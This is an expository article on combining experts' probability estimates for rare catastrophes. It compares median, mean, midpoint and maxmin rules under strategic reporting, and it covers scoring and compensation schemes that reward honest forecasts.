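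Laraki and Varloot combine the experts' probabilities at each threshold separately, then find the probability of each range between thresholds by subtraction. The results are coherent because every earthquake above magnitude 7 is also above magnitude 6. Each expert therefore gives an earthquake above magnitude 6 at least as high a probability as one above magnitude 7, and so do the median, the minimum and the maximum. Laraki and Varloot extend Moulin's theorem to this setting by letting the phantom votes vary with the threshold.

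If causes A and B in the table are replaced by a moderate and a severe catastrophe, the median probability is 5% for at least a moderate catastrophe and zero for a severe one. The panel therefore gives 5% to a moderate catastrophe and zero to a severe one. Taking the highest probability at each threshold instead gives 5% to a severe catastrophe and zero to a moderate one. Laraki and Varloot call this the most cautious response, since it follows the most worried expert at every threshold.

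The protection covers the probability of reaching each threshold, but not the probability of falling between two thresholds. Expert 2 thinks a moderate catastrophe is impossible, yet the median method gives it 5%. Expert 2 can reduce this to zero by falsely reporting that no catastrophe of any kind is possible. But doing so also reduces the panel's probability of at least a moderate catastrophe to zero, when Expert 2 believes it is 5%. Laraki and Varloot prove that only a dictatorship extends the protection to every event, provided that the group's probability for each event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event.

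Laraki and Varloot also prove that only rules that pick the same rank at every threshold, such as the median or the maximum, treat experts alike, prevent this kind of manipulation and satisfy two further conditions. The group's result must make an event certain if every expert is certain of it, and must give an interval on the scale some probability if every expert does. But such rules can ignore a minority completely. If two experts are certain of a moderate catastrophe and a third is certain of a severe one, the result is certainty of one or the other. Their alternative, which uses evenly spaced phantom votes, gives two-thirds probability to the moderate catastrophe and one-third to the severe one, but it can assign zero probability to an interval that every expert considers possible.

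### An honest ideal can be a false probability

When the maximum is strategy-proof, experts have no reason to misstate their *ideal*, the value they want the upper bound to take, but they may still have reason to misstate their credence. An expert with a credence of 10% who wants the upper bound to be 10% has no reason to report anything else. An advocate of the precaution with the same credence wants the upper bound to be above 20%, and can get the precaution under maxmin by reporting a probability above 20%.

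Dietrich and List's test has the same limitation, because it counts an expert as manipulating only if they move the group's figure towards their own credence. If an advocate whose credence is 10% raises the upper bound from 10% to 30%, the bound moves away from that credence, so the test does not count this as manipulation.

Ideals and credences do coincide for some experts. Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, criticize definitions based on closeness to an expert's own belief, arguing that nobody can predict manipulation without specifying the decision and the experts' preferences. In their model, society divides its wealth between investments that pay off in different states of the world, and everyone has the same attitude to gains and risk. In their simplest example, with two states, an expert with credence p values a decision weight of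 f at

p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This is highest at f = p and falls on either side, so the expert wants society to act on the expert's own credence. Under the median, the expert's best report is that credence. Chambers and colleagues leave open whether any comparable rule exists for three or more states.

The precaution is a simpler case. An expert who shares the decision-maker's costs of 20 and 100 and has a credence of 10% wants the decision weight to be below 20%, but does not care how far below. Under the minimum, the median or the maximum, this expert can do no better than report 10%, because if the result is still above 20%, a lower report would not bring it down.

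Different stakes alone can make an expert's ideal decision weight differ from the expert's credence. Suppose an expert with the same credence of 10% would lose 1,000 units in the catastrophe instead of 100, but bears the same cost of 20 for the precaution. This expert favors the precaution at any probability above 2%, and so wants the decision weight to exceed 20%. If the expert does not know the decision-maker's exact threshold, the safest ideal is 100%. Under a median, strategy-proofness then guarantees that the expert can do no better than report 100%, which is ten times the expert's credence, even though strategy-proofness is supposed to secure honesty.

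The difference between what an expert wants and what an expert believes matters in the cases that motivate this research. Laraki and Varloot mention conflicts of interest on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, which follows their recommendations about 70% of the time. A committee member with a financial interest in a drug may prefer an outcome that has little to do with the evidence. A strategy-proof rule would encourage that member to state this preference openly, but the agency wants to know how likely the drug is to cause harm.

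An advocate whose ideal is 100% doesn't need information about the other reports or the ability to work out an effective lie, because reporting 100% is the best choice under the mean, the median and the maximum. Dietrich and List take some comfort from manipulation requiring both, which is true for an expert who wants to move an average to exactly 10%. As they also point out, experts may still value honesty for its own sake or fear for their reputations.

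The median limits each advocate's influence. On the low panel, the top expert cannot raise the median at all, and a report of 100% from any one of the three lowest raises it only to 3%. But if three of the five report 100%, the median is 100%, even though it is still strategy-proof. Galton's argument assumed that cranks were a minority, and the median is useful against advocates only if they are a minority too.

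No rule that uses only the reports can do better at revealing what advocates believe. Suppose two experts both want the decision weight to be 100%, but one has a credence of 1% and the other 10%. If they care only about the decision weight, any report that is best for one is equally good for the other, so the rule cannot give both a positive reason to state their different credences. That would require a reward whose expected value depends on the expert's credence, such as a payment that depends on whether the catastrophe happens.

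## How far strategic experts can move a median, a mean and a range

A decision-maker who cannot make advocates honest can still choose a rule that limits how far their reports move the result. Rules differ widely in how well they do this, and their ranking depends on whether one expert exaggerates or all of them report strategically.

### One exaggerator among honest colleagues

Statisticians describe a rule's resistance to bad data by its *breakdown point*, the share of reports that can move the result without limit. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to work by Hampel in 1968. They count the smallest number of reports that can move the result this way, which is three for the median of five. A set of MIT lecture notes, *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), counts the largest number of bad reports that a rule can withstand,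 which is two for the same median. On either count, the share for the median approaches one half as the panel grows. A single report can move the mean, the minimum or the maximum without limit.

The notes also prove that no rule can withstand bad data in half or more of the reports, provided that adding the same amount to every report adds that amount to the result. If someone shifts half the reports far away, no one can tell from the numbers alone which half is honest.

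On the low panel, the median rises only to 3% if the expert with a credence of 0.5% reports 100%. A second exaggerator could raise it to at most 10%, which an honest expert reported. The first false report alone raises the upper bound from 10% to 100% and the mean from 2.92% to 22.8%, which is high enough for a decision-maker using the mean to buy the precaution.

No reported probability can exceed 100%, and according to the MIT notes, a rule whose results cannot leave a bounded interval never literally breaks down. But one report can move the mean of n reports by at most 1/n, so a larger panel makes the mean harder to move. Suppose the panel has 100 members, 20 at each of the five credences. The mean is still 2.92%, but a member at 10% who reports 100% raises it by only 0.9 percentage points, and 19 of them would have to do so to lift it above 20%. Moving the median that far takes about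 half the panel, while moving the upper bound that far still takes only one member.

The breakdown point can mislead, as geometric pooling shows. One report of exactly 100% moves the geometric pool to 100%, provided nobody reports zero, so by this measure the rule is as fragile as the maximum. But if the top expert on the low panel reports 99.99%, the pool rises only from 1.1% to about 10%. A decision-maker can therefore remove most of the danger by refusing reports of exactly 0% and 100%.

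Such a refusal does little to protect the range. Elkin and Pettigrew describe an expert with radically unsupported views who knows that the group will keep every opinion. By submitting a number near 0 or 1, this expert can leave the group with a range such as 1% to 99%, which gives almost no information. Elkin and Pettigrew would like to give such a person little weight, but the range has no weights to adjust.

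If experts may report intervals, one expert can move both bounds of the panel's range. Banks that model operational risk sometimes combine experts' intervals by taking the lowest lower end and the highest upper end. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013) warns that a single inconclusive opinion then determines the result. Leaving out the wholly inconclusive answers does not solve the problem, because a very wide answer can still set both bounds. The expert need not even lie, since "somewhere between 0% and 100%" is true of any probability. That answer secures the precaution under maxmin but blocks it under the unanimity rule when inaction is the status quo.

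### When everyone reports strategically under the mean

So far only one expert has exaggerated, but if the others notice, they will adjust their own reports. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, worked out the outcome of such adjustments when the result is an average. One of their examples is Ontario, where households could direct their property taxes to public or separate school boards. Each side's share is then the average of the households' choices, weighted by the tax they pay.

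Suppose the mean of n equally weighted reports would be S if one expert reported zero. That expert can move the mean anywhere from S to S + 1/n. If the expert's ideal lies in that range, reporting n times the difference between the ideal and S achieves it exactly. If the ideal is below S, the best report is 0%, and if it is above S + 1/n, the best report is 100%, but in both cases the mean still misses the ideal.

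A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of reports in which nobody can gain by changing only their own report. Here, experts whose ideal is above the final mean report 100%, those whose ideal is below it report 0%, and only those whose ideal equals it may report something in between. Only one final mean is possible. Suppose there were two. In the equilibrium with the higher mean, only experts whose ideals are at least that high report above 0%. Their ideals are also above the lower mean, so they all report 100% in the other equilibrium. The lower mean would then be at least as large as the higher one, which is impossible.

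Renault and Trannoy prove that the outcome is a median of the ideals and some fixed numbers. With equal weights it is

median(b₁, …, bₙ, 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n),

where b₁ to bₙ are the ideals. In their example, four people have ideals of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The first two report 1 and the others report 0, so the outcome is 0.5.

This is Moulin's formula with evenly spaced phantom votes, the rule called the uniform median above. A decision-maker who takes the mean of strategic reports therefore gets the result of a strategy-proof rule. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) describes a proof that, of all ways to place the phantom votes, even spacing keeps the result closest to the honest mean in the worst case. In the low panel, which is not the worst case, the ordinary median of 1% is much closer to the honest mean of 2.92% than the uniform median of 10% is.

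*Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules* (Yamamura and Kawasaki, 2013) shows that under the mean and a family of similar rules, experts who keep revising their reports in response to each other always reach the equilibrium, so they do not need to work it out in advance. Suppose every member of the low panel wants the decision weight to equal their own credence. The top expert first raises their report from 10% to 45.4%, which brings the mean to 10%. The other four consider this too high and cut their reports to zero. The top expert then moves to 50%, which restores the mean to 10% and leaves all five experts reporting probabilities they do not believe.

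Agreements among some experts would not change this. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, cite a proof by Bilodeau that no group can improve the outcome for all its members by changing their reports together. They also point to a French training tax that firms could divide among schools and colleges as they wished. Firms, especially small ones, typically gave it all to one institution. This fits the prediction of extreme votes, though small firms may simply have wanted to avoid paperwork.

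### Why small probabilities make the mean vulnerable

On a large panel with equal weights, the outcome y is the point at which the share of experts whose ideals exceed y is equal to y itself. Renault and Trannoy use this to find how far strategic reporting can move the mean. If the average ideal is μ, then

1 − √(1 − μ) ≤ y ≤ √μ.

The largest absolute distortion these bounds allow is 25 percentage points, which can occur when μ is 25% or 75%. Relative to the honest mean, the distortion can be much larger when μ is small. If μ is 1%, the outcome can be as high as 10%, and if μ is 0.01%, it can be as high as 1%, a hundred times the honest mean.

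In the first case, a tenth of the experts want a figure of 10% and the rest want zero. The worried tenth report 100%, the others report zero, and the mean is 10%. The worried experts have almost the entire scale in which to exaggerate, but the others can't report less than zero to offset them.

When the average ideal is below 25%, strategic reporting can distort the mean by more than the gap between the honest mean and the median. On the low panel, it raises the mean by 7.1 percentage points, while the median is only 1.9 points below the honest mean. A decision-maker who wanted to know the honest mean would come closer by using the median.

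Renault and Trannoy regard the influence of a minority as an advantage of averaging. If a town is divided between supporters of two kinds of school, it would fund only one kind under majority voting but some of each under averaging. This argument is weaker for a panel of forecasters, since they are not entitled to a share of the result. But it has some force if the worried minority might know something that the majority does not, because the median would not reflect how worried they are.

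### Strategic play under the Hurwicz rule

Renault and Trannoy did not study the Hurwicz rule, but similar reasoning gives a result for it. The decision weight cannot settle below α if at least one expert wants it at α or higher. That expert could raise it by reporting a higher probability, unless the upper bound were already 100%, and an upper bound of 100% makes the weight at least α, whatever the lower bound. Likewise, the weight cannot settle above α if at least one expert wants it at α or lower, because that expert would push the lower bound to zero, which makes the weight at most α.

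If α lies between the lowest and highest ideals, the outcome is therefore α. If every ideal is below α, the expert with the highest ideal can set the upper bound so that the decision weight equals that ideal, while everyone else reports zero. If every ideal is above α, the expert with the lowest ideal can do the same with the lower bound, while everyone else reports 100%. In both cases the outcome is the ideal nearest to α. On the low panel, with α = ½ and ideals equal to credences, the top expert reports 20%, the others report zero and the decision weight is 10%.

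There are other equilibria when every ideal is on the same side of α, because several experts may report the same upper or lower bound. Suppose two members of the low panel report 100% and the other three report zero. The decision weight is 50%, although nobody wants it above 10%. Neither of the two can lower the upper bound alone, so neither gains by changing their report. If both instead report the same lower figure, any decision weight from 10% to 50% can persist for the same reason.

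These extra equilibria disappear if experts can talk to each other, since the two who report 100% would both gain by lowering their reports together. Yamamura (2011), in *On Coalitional Stability and Single-peakedness*, proves a general theorem about outcomes that no group can improve on. It applies when each expert has one report that lowers the result as far as possible and another that raises it as far as possible, whatever the others report, and can also reach every value in between. The stable outcome is then a median of the experts' ideal results and a set of fixed votes. Each fixed vote is the result when some experts lower it as far as they can and the rest raise it as far as they can.

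Under the Hurwicz rule, the outcome is α whenever some experts report 0% and the rest report 100%, so all n − 1 fixed votes that matter are at α. The median of the n ideals and n − 1 copies of α is α if α lies between the lowest and highest ideals, and the ideal closest to α otherwise, which confirms the result above.

The median also has extra equilibria. Núñez and Xefteris (2017) point out in *Implementation via approval mechanisms* that if every expert reports the same number, no single change moves the median, so any number can persist. These equilibria are less troubling for the median than for the Hurwicz rule because the median is strategy-proof, so an expert who is unsure what others will do can safely report their ideal.

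### The four rules on the low panel

In effect, each rule is a choice of where to put the fixed votes. The table shows the four fixed votes for a panel of five and the resulting decision weights on the low panel. The first column of results assumes honest reports. The second assumes that experts report strategically and that each one's ideal is their own credence. The third is the same, except that the top expert is an advocate with an ideal of 100%. The last two columns leave out the extra equilibria.

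| Rule | Fixed votes | Honest reports | Strategic, ideals equal to credences | Strategic, top expert's ideal is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0%, 0%, 100%, 100% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Mean | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 2.92% | 10% | 20% |
| Midpoint (Hurwicz, α = ½) | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 5.05% | 10% | 50% |
| Maximum | 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 10% | 10% | 100% |

In the second column of results, strategic reporting raises both the mean and the midpoint to the highest credence any expert holds, and the mean moves further. The maximum does not move, because an expert who only wants their own credence to prevail has no reason to exaggerate under it. When the event is rare and the panel is small, strategic reporting can raise the mean, often thought of as the moderate choice, to the maximum.

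This happens to the mean whenever every ideal is below 1/n, which is 20% for a panel of five. On a panel of 50, a lone expert with an ideal of 10% could not raise the mean that far. If the other 49 wanted 1% or less, they would report 0%, the lone expert would report 100%, and the mean would be 2%. Under the midpoint, that expert would still get 10%, however many such colleagues were added.

A single advocate makes the rules' results differ much more. In the last column, the mean reaches 20%, the threshold at which the two options tie, and a second advocate would raise it to 40%. A decision-maker who uses the midpoint or the maximum buys the precaution.

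The midpoint has a further problem if there are advocates on both sides. Suppose the expert with the lowest credence on each panel wants a decision weight of 0% and the one with the highest wants 100%. The midpoint is then 50% for both the low panel and the high panel, although their honest medians are 1% and 40%. For any α, the decision weight equals α, which the decision-maker chose before asking anyone, so it contains no information about the catastrophe. The maximum is likewise 100% for both panels. The mean is 20% for the low panel and 40% for the high one, so it still reflects some of what the other three experts believe, and the median stays at 1% and 40%.

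### Wide ranges from honest experts

A range can also become wide without any dishonesty. Nau (1999) argues in *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities* that keeping every opinion produces a set that reflects only the least informative ones. Keeping only what all the opinions have in common also fails, because they may have nothing in common. If each expert gives a single probability, this happens as soon as two disagree. Karge (2024) studies a related effect called dilation, in which pooling experts' intervals makes the group's interval wider, and proposes a voting rule to handle it.

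A simple model shows how fast the range grows. Forecasters' errors are often easier to describe in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, than in probabilities. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), for example, assumes that experts' log-odds follow a normal distribution. Suppose the distribution is centered on a probability of 1% and has a standard deviation of 1.5, slightly less than the spread on the low panel. About two-thirds of the experts then have credences between 0.2% and 4.3%. The table gives typical lowest and highest reports from independent, honest experts, based on the expected log-odds of each.

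| Experts | Typical lowest report | Typical highest report | Chance that some report exceeds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2% | 5% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 30% | 80% |

All of these panels are drawn from the same population and have the same evidence. At every size, the median is typically about 1% and the mean about 2.6%. But under maxmin, a decision-maker who consults ten experts will probably do nothing, while one who consults a hundred will probably take the precaution. Under the unanimity rule with inaction as the status quo, adding experts tends to make the precaution less likely, because each additional expert might report a low probability.

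Experts who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, and shared errors move the whole panel up or down without widening its range. If half of the variance were shared and the panel remained centered on 1%, the typical highest report from 100 experts would be about 13%, compared with 30% if all errors were independent. The narrower range would look more precise, although the panel as a whole could be just as wrong. Extreme estimates would widen the range if they were more common than in a normal distribution.

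A large honest panel also makes an advocate's exaggeration harder to detect. A report of 30% looks odd on a panel of five whose other members report 5% or less, but honest disagreement among a hundred experts would produce a highest report of about 30%. A decision-maker then can't tell from the number alone whether the expert believes it.

Whoever chooses the panel can also move the bounds of the range. Suppose someone knows roughly what each of the 100 honest experts thinks and can invite ten of them. The ten least worried would give a range of about 0.02% to 0.14%, and the ten most worried a range of about 7% to 30%. Everyone on both panels would be telling the truth, so rewards for honest reporting would not prevent this.

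Such a complete selection would also distort the median, but a partial one affects the rules very differently. Replacing one member of a randomly chosen panel of ten with the most worried of the hundred typically raises the upper bound from 9% to 30%, while the median hardly changes. To move the median above 5%, the organizer would have to fill about half the seats with worried experts, which other people are more likely to notice. Lowering the upper bound is also harder than raising it, because the organizer has to keep out every worried expert instead of inviting just one. Under maxmin, an organizer who favors precaution can achieve much the same result by consulting widely, which looks thorough and may be done only for the sake of thoroughness.

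## Rewarding accuracy when experts care about the decision

No rule that uses only the reports can make advocates reveal their credences, but a reward that depends on what happens might. The decision-maker could pay each expert by a proper scoring rule if everyone will eventually learn whether the catastrophe occurred, though often they won't. An advocate would then have to weigh the reward for accuracy against the value of changing the decision.

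### How far a stake bends a report

Let the reward be a fixed fee minus k times the squared difference between the report and the outcome, so that k is the most an expert can lose through inaccuracy. Let s be the outside stake, meaning what the expert would gain if the decision weight rose from 0% to 100%, with smaller rises worth proportionally less. If the expert is the only adviser, the decision weight is simply the report r. Compared with honestly reporting p, the expert's expected gain is

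s(r − p) − k(r − p)²,

which is largest at r = p + s/(2k).

Any positive stake in the decision therefore produces some exaggeration, however large the reward for accuracy. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the gain from the decision grows in proportion to it, so a small enough exaggeration always benefits the expert. Exaggerating by ten percentage points instead of one raises the penalty a hundredfold, from 0.0001k to 0.01k, but raises the gain only tenfold. Doubling k halves the exaggeration.

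Under the mean of n experts, each report has only 1/n of the influence, so the expert adds s/(2kn) to the honest figure. Under maxmin, an expert whose credence is below the highest of the other reports, U, gains nothing from a small exaggeration, because the upper bound stays at U. The only lie worth considering is one that goes past U. The best such lie is again p + s/(2k), and its net gain is

s²/(4k) − s(U − p),

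which is positive only if s exceeds 4k(U − p). Below that stake, the expert is completely honest. Above it, the report jumps past U and lands at least as far above it as the expert's credence is below it.

On the low panel, U is 10% if the other experts report honestly. With k = 1, the expert whose credence is 1% reports 1% until the stake s passes 0.36, at which point the report jumps to 19%. If the mean of the five reports guided the decision instead, the same stake would lead this expert to report 4.6%.

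| Stake s, with k = 1 | Report as only adviser | Report under the mean of five | Report under maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 5% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 31% | 7% | 31% |

Scoring works better under maxmin than under the mean for experts in the middle of a panel, as long as their stakes are modest. But it doesn't work for the expert at the top, who already sets the upper bound and can raise it without first having to exceed anyone else's report. With a stake of 0.36, the top expert, whose credence is 10%, reports 28%.

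If all five members have that stake, only one of them needs to lie. Once the top expert reports 28%, the others would lose more from inaccuracy than they could gain by reporting a higher number, so they report honestly. In a second equilibrium, the expert whose true estimate is 3% reports 21% and the top expert reports honestly. Each advocate would prefer that a colleague lie, because lying now means being penalized for inaccuracy. If the panel's mean is used instead, all five exaggerate by 3.6 points, and the mean rises from 2.92% to 6.52%.

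The same reasoning applies to advocates of inaction when the decision depends on the lower bound. On the high panel, the expert with a credence of 30% reports it honestly until the stake exceeds 0.2k and then reports less than 20%, undercutting the colleague at 25%.

### When only the final choice matters

Many advocates care only about whether the decision-maker buys the precaution, not about the exact decision weight. Under maxmin, reporting just over 20% costs the top expert on the low panel about 0.01k and the expert at 0.1% just under 0.04k. If k is 1,000 dollars, the top expert will lie for any benefit above 10 dollars, and every member will lie for 40 dollars.

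When the decision uses the panel's mean, a lone advocate's lie carries a penalty of 0.73k, but five advocates can shift the mean just as far by adding about 17 points each, for a penalty of only 0.03k apiece. Because the penalty is squared, one large lie is penalized more than several moderate ones with the same combined effect. Scoring therefore protects the mean well against a lone advocate but poorly against a panel that leans one way.

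An expert whose credence is just below the threshold can change the decision while giving up very little expected reward. At a credence of 19%, the necessary lie lowers that reward by 0.0001k. The harm is also small, since at a true probability of 19% the decision-maker spends 20 units to avoid an expected loss of 19.

### Boutilier's compensation rules

In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2012), the computer scientist Craig Boutilier worked out what a decision-maker would have to pay experts who care about the decision to make them report honestly. In his example, a company's strategy officer asks a division head how likely it is that demand for a new product will be high, and authorizes research if the answer is above some threshold. The division head gains influence if the research goes ahead, but loses power if the product then fails. An expert's benefit can therefore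 depend on both the decision and the outcome.

The model has one expert, who reports a probability, and a decision-maker, who chooses the best option given that report. After the outcome is known, the decision-maker pays the expert an amount that depends on the report and the outcome. The expert cares about the total of this payment and the benefit from the decision. Boutilier proves that honesty is always the best policy exactly when

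payment = proper score − the expert's own benefit from the decision taken.

The expert's total payoff then equals the proper score, so the expert gains nothing by changing the decision. No other kind of payment works, because the total payoff must behave like a proper score.

The theorem describes all the proper scores that can go into this formula. Each report earns one score if the event happens and another if it does not, so its expected score is a straight line as a function of the expert's credence. Honesty is best if each report's line touches a convex curve at the credence equal to that report and lies on or below the curve everywhere else. The curve gives an honest expert's expected score at each credence. For the squared penalty, it is −kp(1 − p), plus any fixed fee. If the curve is strictly convex, any dishonest report lowers the expert's expected score.

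In the precaution case, suppose the only adviser has a credence of 10% and would gain 5 units from the precaution, whatever happens. With k at 100, an honest report has an expected penalty of 9, and a report just above 20% has one of about 10. Lying adds about 1 to the expected penalty but gains the expert 5, so the expert lies. Under Boutilier's rule, the decision-maker deducts 5 from the payment whenever the precaution goes ahead, so lying leaves the expert about 1 worse off. With the deduction, any positive k makes honesty strictly better. Without it, k would have to be at least 500 for this expert, and no single k would be enough for everyone with a credence below 20%.

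An expert who can refuse to take part may do so, hoping that the decision-maker will buy the precaution anyway. To prevent this, Boutilier requires that an honest expert always end up at least as well off as under their favorite decision. The cheapest such rule pays the expert 5 if the decision-maker does nothing and 0 if the decision-maker buys the precaution. The expert is then indifferent between the two decisions, so adding a small reward for accuracy gives them a reason to be honest. In general, the payment can be as large as the greatest difference a decision could make to the expert.

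### Why the payer must know the expert's interests

If the decision-maker deducts 5 from an expert who gains 8, a stake of 3 remains and distorts the report as before. Boutilier shows that if the decision-maker knows each of the expert's possible benefits to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying. This limit falls to δ if the decision-maker estimates every benefit at the same point of its range, such as the midpoint. With the squared penalty, the report can then differ from the expert's belief by at most √(δ/k). For δ = 4 and k = 100, that is 20 percentage points, enough for an expert who believes 1% to report a probability past the threshold. The decision-maker would have to quadruple the reward to halve this maximum difference.

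The decision-maker can't simply ask experts about their interests. Under the cheapest rule, an expert who values the precaution at 5 but claims to value it at 50 receives 50 if the decision-maker does nothing. That expert would then have a reason to understate the danger.

Keeping the decision threshold secret helps a little. An expert who doesn't know the threshold is less sure that a given lie will work, but Boutilier notes that some incentive remains for anyone who thinks the threshold is probably close to their credence. The compensation rule doesn't require secrecy or disclosure. The decision-maker only has to promise to deduct whatever the expert gains from the decision, and let the expert verify afterwards which decision was made.

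Boutilier points out that lies need to be penalized only near the thresholds at which the decision changes, so a limited budget is better concentrated there. Suppose an expert loses k if they reported 20% or less and the catastrophe happens, and k/4 if they reported more than 20% and it doesn't. For an expert who believes the probability is 10%, reporting more than 20% raises the expected loss from 0.1k to 0.225k. This increase is 12.5 times as large as under the squared penalty with the same maximum loss. The expert's losses are a fixed share of the decision-maker's regret, which is 80 units for wrongly doing nothing and 20 for wrongly buying the precaution. The scheme alone gives experts no reason to distinguish 1% from 10%, so it needs a small squared penalty as well.

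### A stake of billions of lives

Suppose an expert thinks that a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, gives it a probability of 10%, and faces a government that will act only above 20%. By the expert's figures, inaction would lead to 800 million deaths on average. Even if the expert would pay only 1,000 dollars to save a stranger's life, the compensation for inaction would have to be worth 800 billion dollars in expectation, and it would be payable only after the catastrophe. Using the squared penalty alone would be even worse, because k would have to be 100 times the stake, or 80 trillion dollars. Even if the government estimated the stake to within 1%, it could leave 8 billion dollars uncompensated.

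Boutilier's rule pays nothing to an expert who would always make the same choice as the decision-maker, however many lives are at stake. Compensation is needed when the two would act at different probabilities. The expert described earlier, who would lose 1,000 units in the catastrophe and 20 from the precaution, favors the precaution at any probability above 2%. With a credence of 10%, this expert would need 80 units to accept inaction. The precaution costs the decision-maker only 20, so taking it would cost less than compensating the expert for an honest report.

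Boutilier expects compensation to be worthwhile mainly when the expert's stake is small compared with the decision-maker's, as with outside consultants to a company. That is reasonable advice for a company, but people who have spent years studying a catastrophe often care deeply about preventing it. A government that excluded anyone with a large stake might therefore lose much of the expertise it wanted.

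Larger panels cost more to reward when experts have stakes in the decision. In some prediction markets, each forecaster pays the previous one for the forecast being replaced, and the organizer pays only the last. Boutilier found that such stakes largely eliminate this saving, because the organizer must also compensate forecasters for benefits they lose when others change the forecast. Even if their interests are identical, the subsidy seems to grow in proportion to their number.

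### When the decision changes what can be observed

Boutilier assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event. An effective precaution does affect it, and experts may then lie even if they care only about their scores. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Under the current forecast, solar has a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. The company observes only the chosen option's result, so it pays only for improvements to that option's forecast.

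If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they didn't improve the wind forecast. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but falsely says that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment, and pays the expert for the correction.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision-maker can make honesty an expert's strictly best strategy only by giving every option some chance of being chosen. For a catastrophe, this means using a lottery that sometimes leaves people unprotected, even after experts have shown that protection is worthwhile. The chance could be small, but a decision-maker might reasonably refuse to take it. As an alternative, Chen and colleagues study asking one expert for a recommendation and rewarding the expert according to the result. This avoids the lottery but gives the decision-maker no range of probabilities.

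### Experts who report ranges

So far we have assumed that each expert has a single credence. Some experts would rather say that the probability is between 1% and 10%, and a decision-maker who wants to preserve uncertainty would like to know their range. But no scoring rule can give experts a strict incentive to report such ranges honestly. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved a version of this in 2012, and *Scoring imprecise credences*, by Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, generalized it slightly.

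Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that, under a proper score, an expert with a precise credence loses nothing in expectation by claiming complete ignorance. They call a score proper if an honest report has at least as high an expected score as any other report, whichever probability in the expert's range is used to calculate it. Suppose one expert has no idea, so their range is 0–100%, and a second has a credence of exactly 10%. The first expert's range includes 10%, so at that probability the expected score for reporting "0–100%" must be at least as high as for reporting "10%". For the second expert, the expected score for "10%" must be at least as high as for "0–100%". The two reports therefore have the same expected score at 10%, and the second expert does equally well with either.

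In fact, a proper score can't reward one range over another. Each report's expected score is a straight-line function of the probability. The line for "10%" can never rise above the line for "0–100%", and the two lines meet at 10%, so they must be identical. The same argument applies to every other report except absolute certainty.

This matters more for advocates than for disinterested forecasters. When experts report a single probability, even a small lie lowers their expected score. If the score is the same for every range, an expert who believes 1–2% can report 0–100% without lowering their score, and the slightest interest in the decision is enough reason to do so.

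Philosophers reached the same result while asking whether accuracy can justify imprecise beliefs. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, argues that anyone who judges beliefs only by accuracy must deny that vague evidence requires imprecise ones, and will have trouble even permitting them. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would instead drop the requirement that people consider only their own beliefs rational. If one forecaster says 90% and another 90.1%, neither has to call the other irrational. James Joyce, whose theory they criticize, would give up the assumption that a single number can always measure inaccuracy. Neither proposal helps a decision-maker much, because a payment has to be a number, and a score that merely allows honesty gives an advocate no reason to be honest.

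Another approach is to score single probabilities in the ordinary way and ask which forecasts the expert would be willing to submit. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that if an expert lists every forecast that is best according to some probability in their set, the list is the set itself. The list also reveals gaps in the set, such as when an expert knows that a coin's chance of heads is either a quarter or three-quarters but nothing in between. But by the impossibility result, no score for the whole list can give the expert a strict incentive to make it complete.

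A cautious expert asked for one number can report a high one without wishing to influence anyone. Schervish and colleagues prove that an expert who applies maxmin to the squared penalty reports the point in their range closest to 50%, where the penalty is the same whether or not the event happens. For a rare catastrophe, that point is the top of the range, so an expert who believes the probability is 1–10% reports 10%. A decision-maker who then applies maxmin to the panel uses the highest of these upper ends, and one who looks at the lowest report sees only the lowest upper end.

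### A lottery over decision rules

In Singh and colleagues' solution, the decision-maker first explains how they will use the range. The expert receives a fixed share of the decision-maker's resulting gains or losses, and judges their own uncertainty by the announced rule. An honest report leads to the decision that looks best by that rule, so the expert can't do better by lying.

But other reports may earn the expert just as much. If the decision-maker announces that they will use the midpoint, an expert who believes 40–60% can report 50% instead. If the decision-maker announces maxmin and the event is a catastrophe, only the upper end matters, so an expert who believes 1–10% earns the same by reporting 0–10% or exactly 10%. If another agency uses the same report under the unanimity rule, an advocate can reduce the lower end to block action there without earning less. Singh and colleagues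 prove that no single announced rule avoids such ties, provided the rule follows every comparison between options that comes out the same way under all the probabilities in the range.

They therefore propose announcing a lottery. After receiving a range, the decision-maker applies the Hurwicz rule to it with a randomly drawn α. If every α has some chance, the expert has to get both ends right. Suppose the payment is a squared penalty, α is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the report misses the lower and upper ends by e and f. The expected cost of the errors is

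k(e² + ef + f²) / 3,

which is zero only when both are zero. For the expert who believes 40–60%, reporting exactly 50% now costs 0.0033k. Singh and colleagues simulated this case and found that the honest range alone had the highest expected score under the lottery, while other reports tied with it under the fixed midpoint and worst-case rules.

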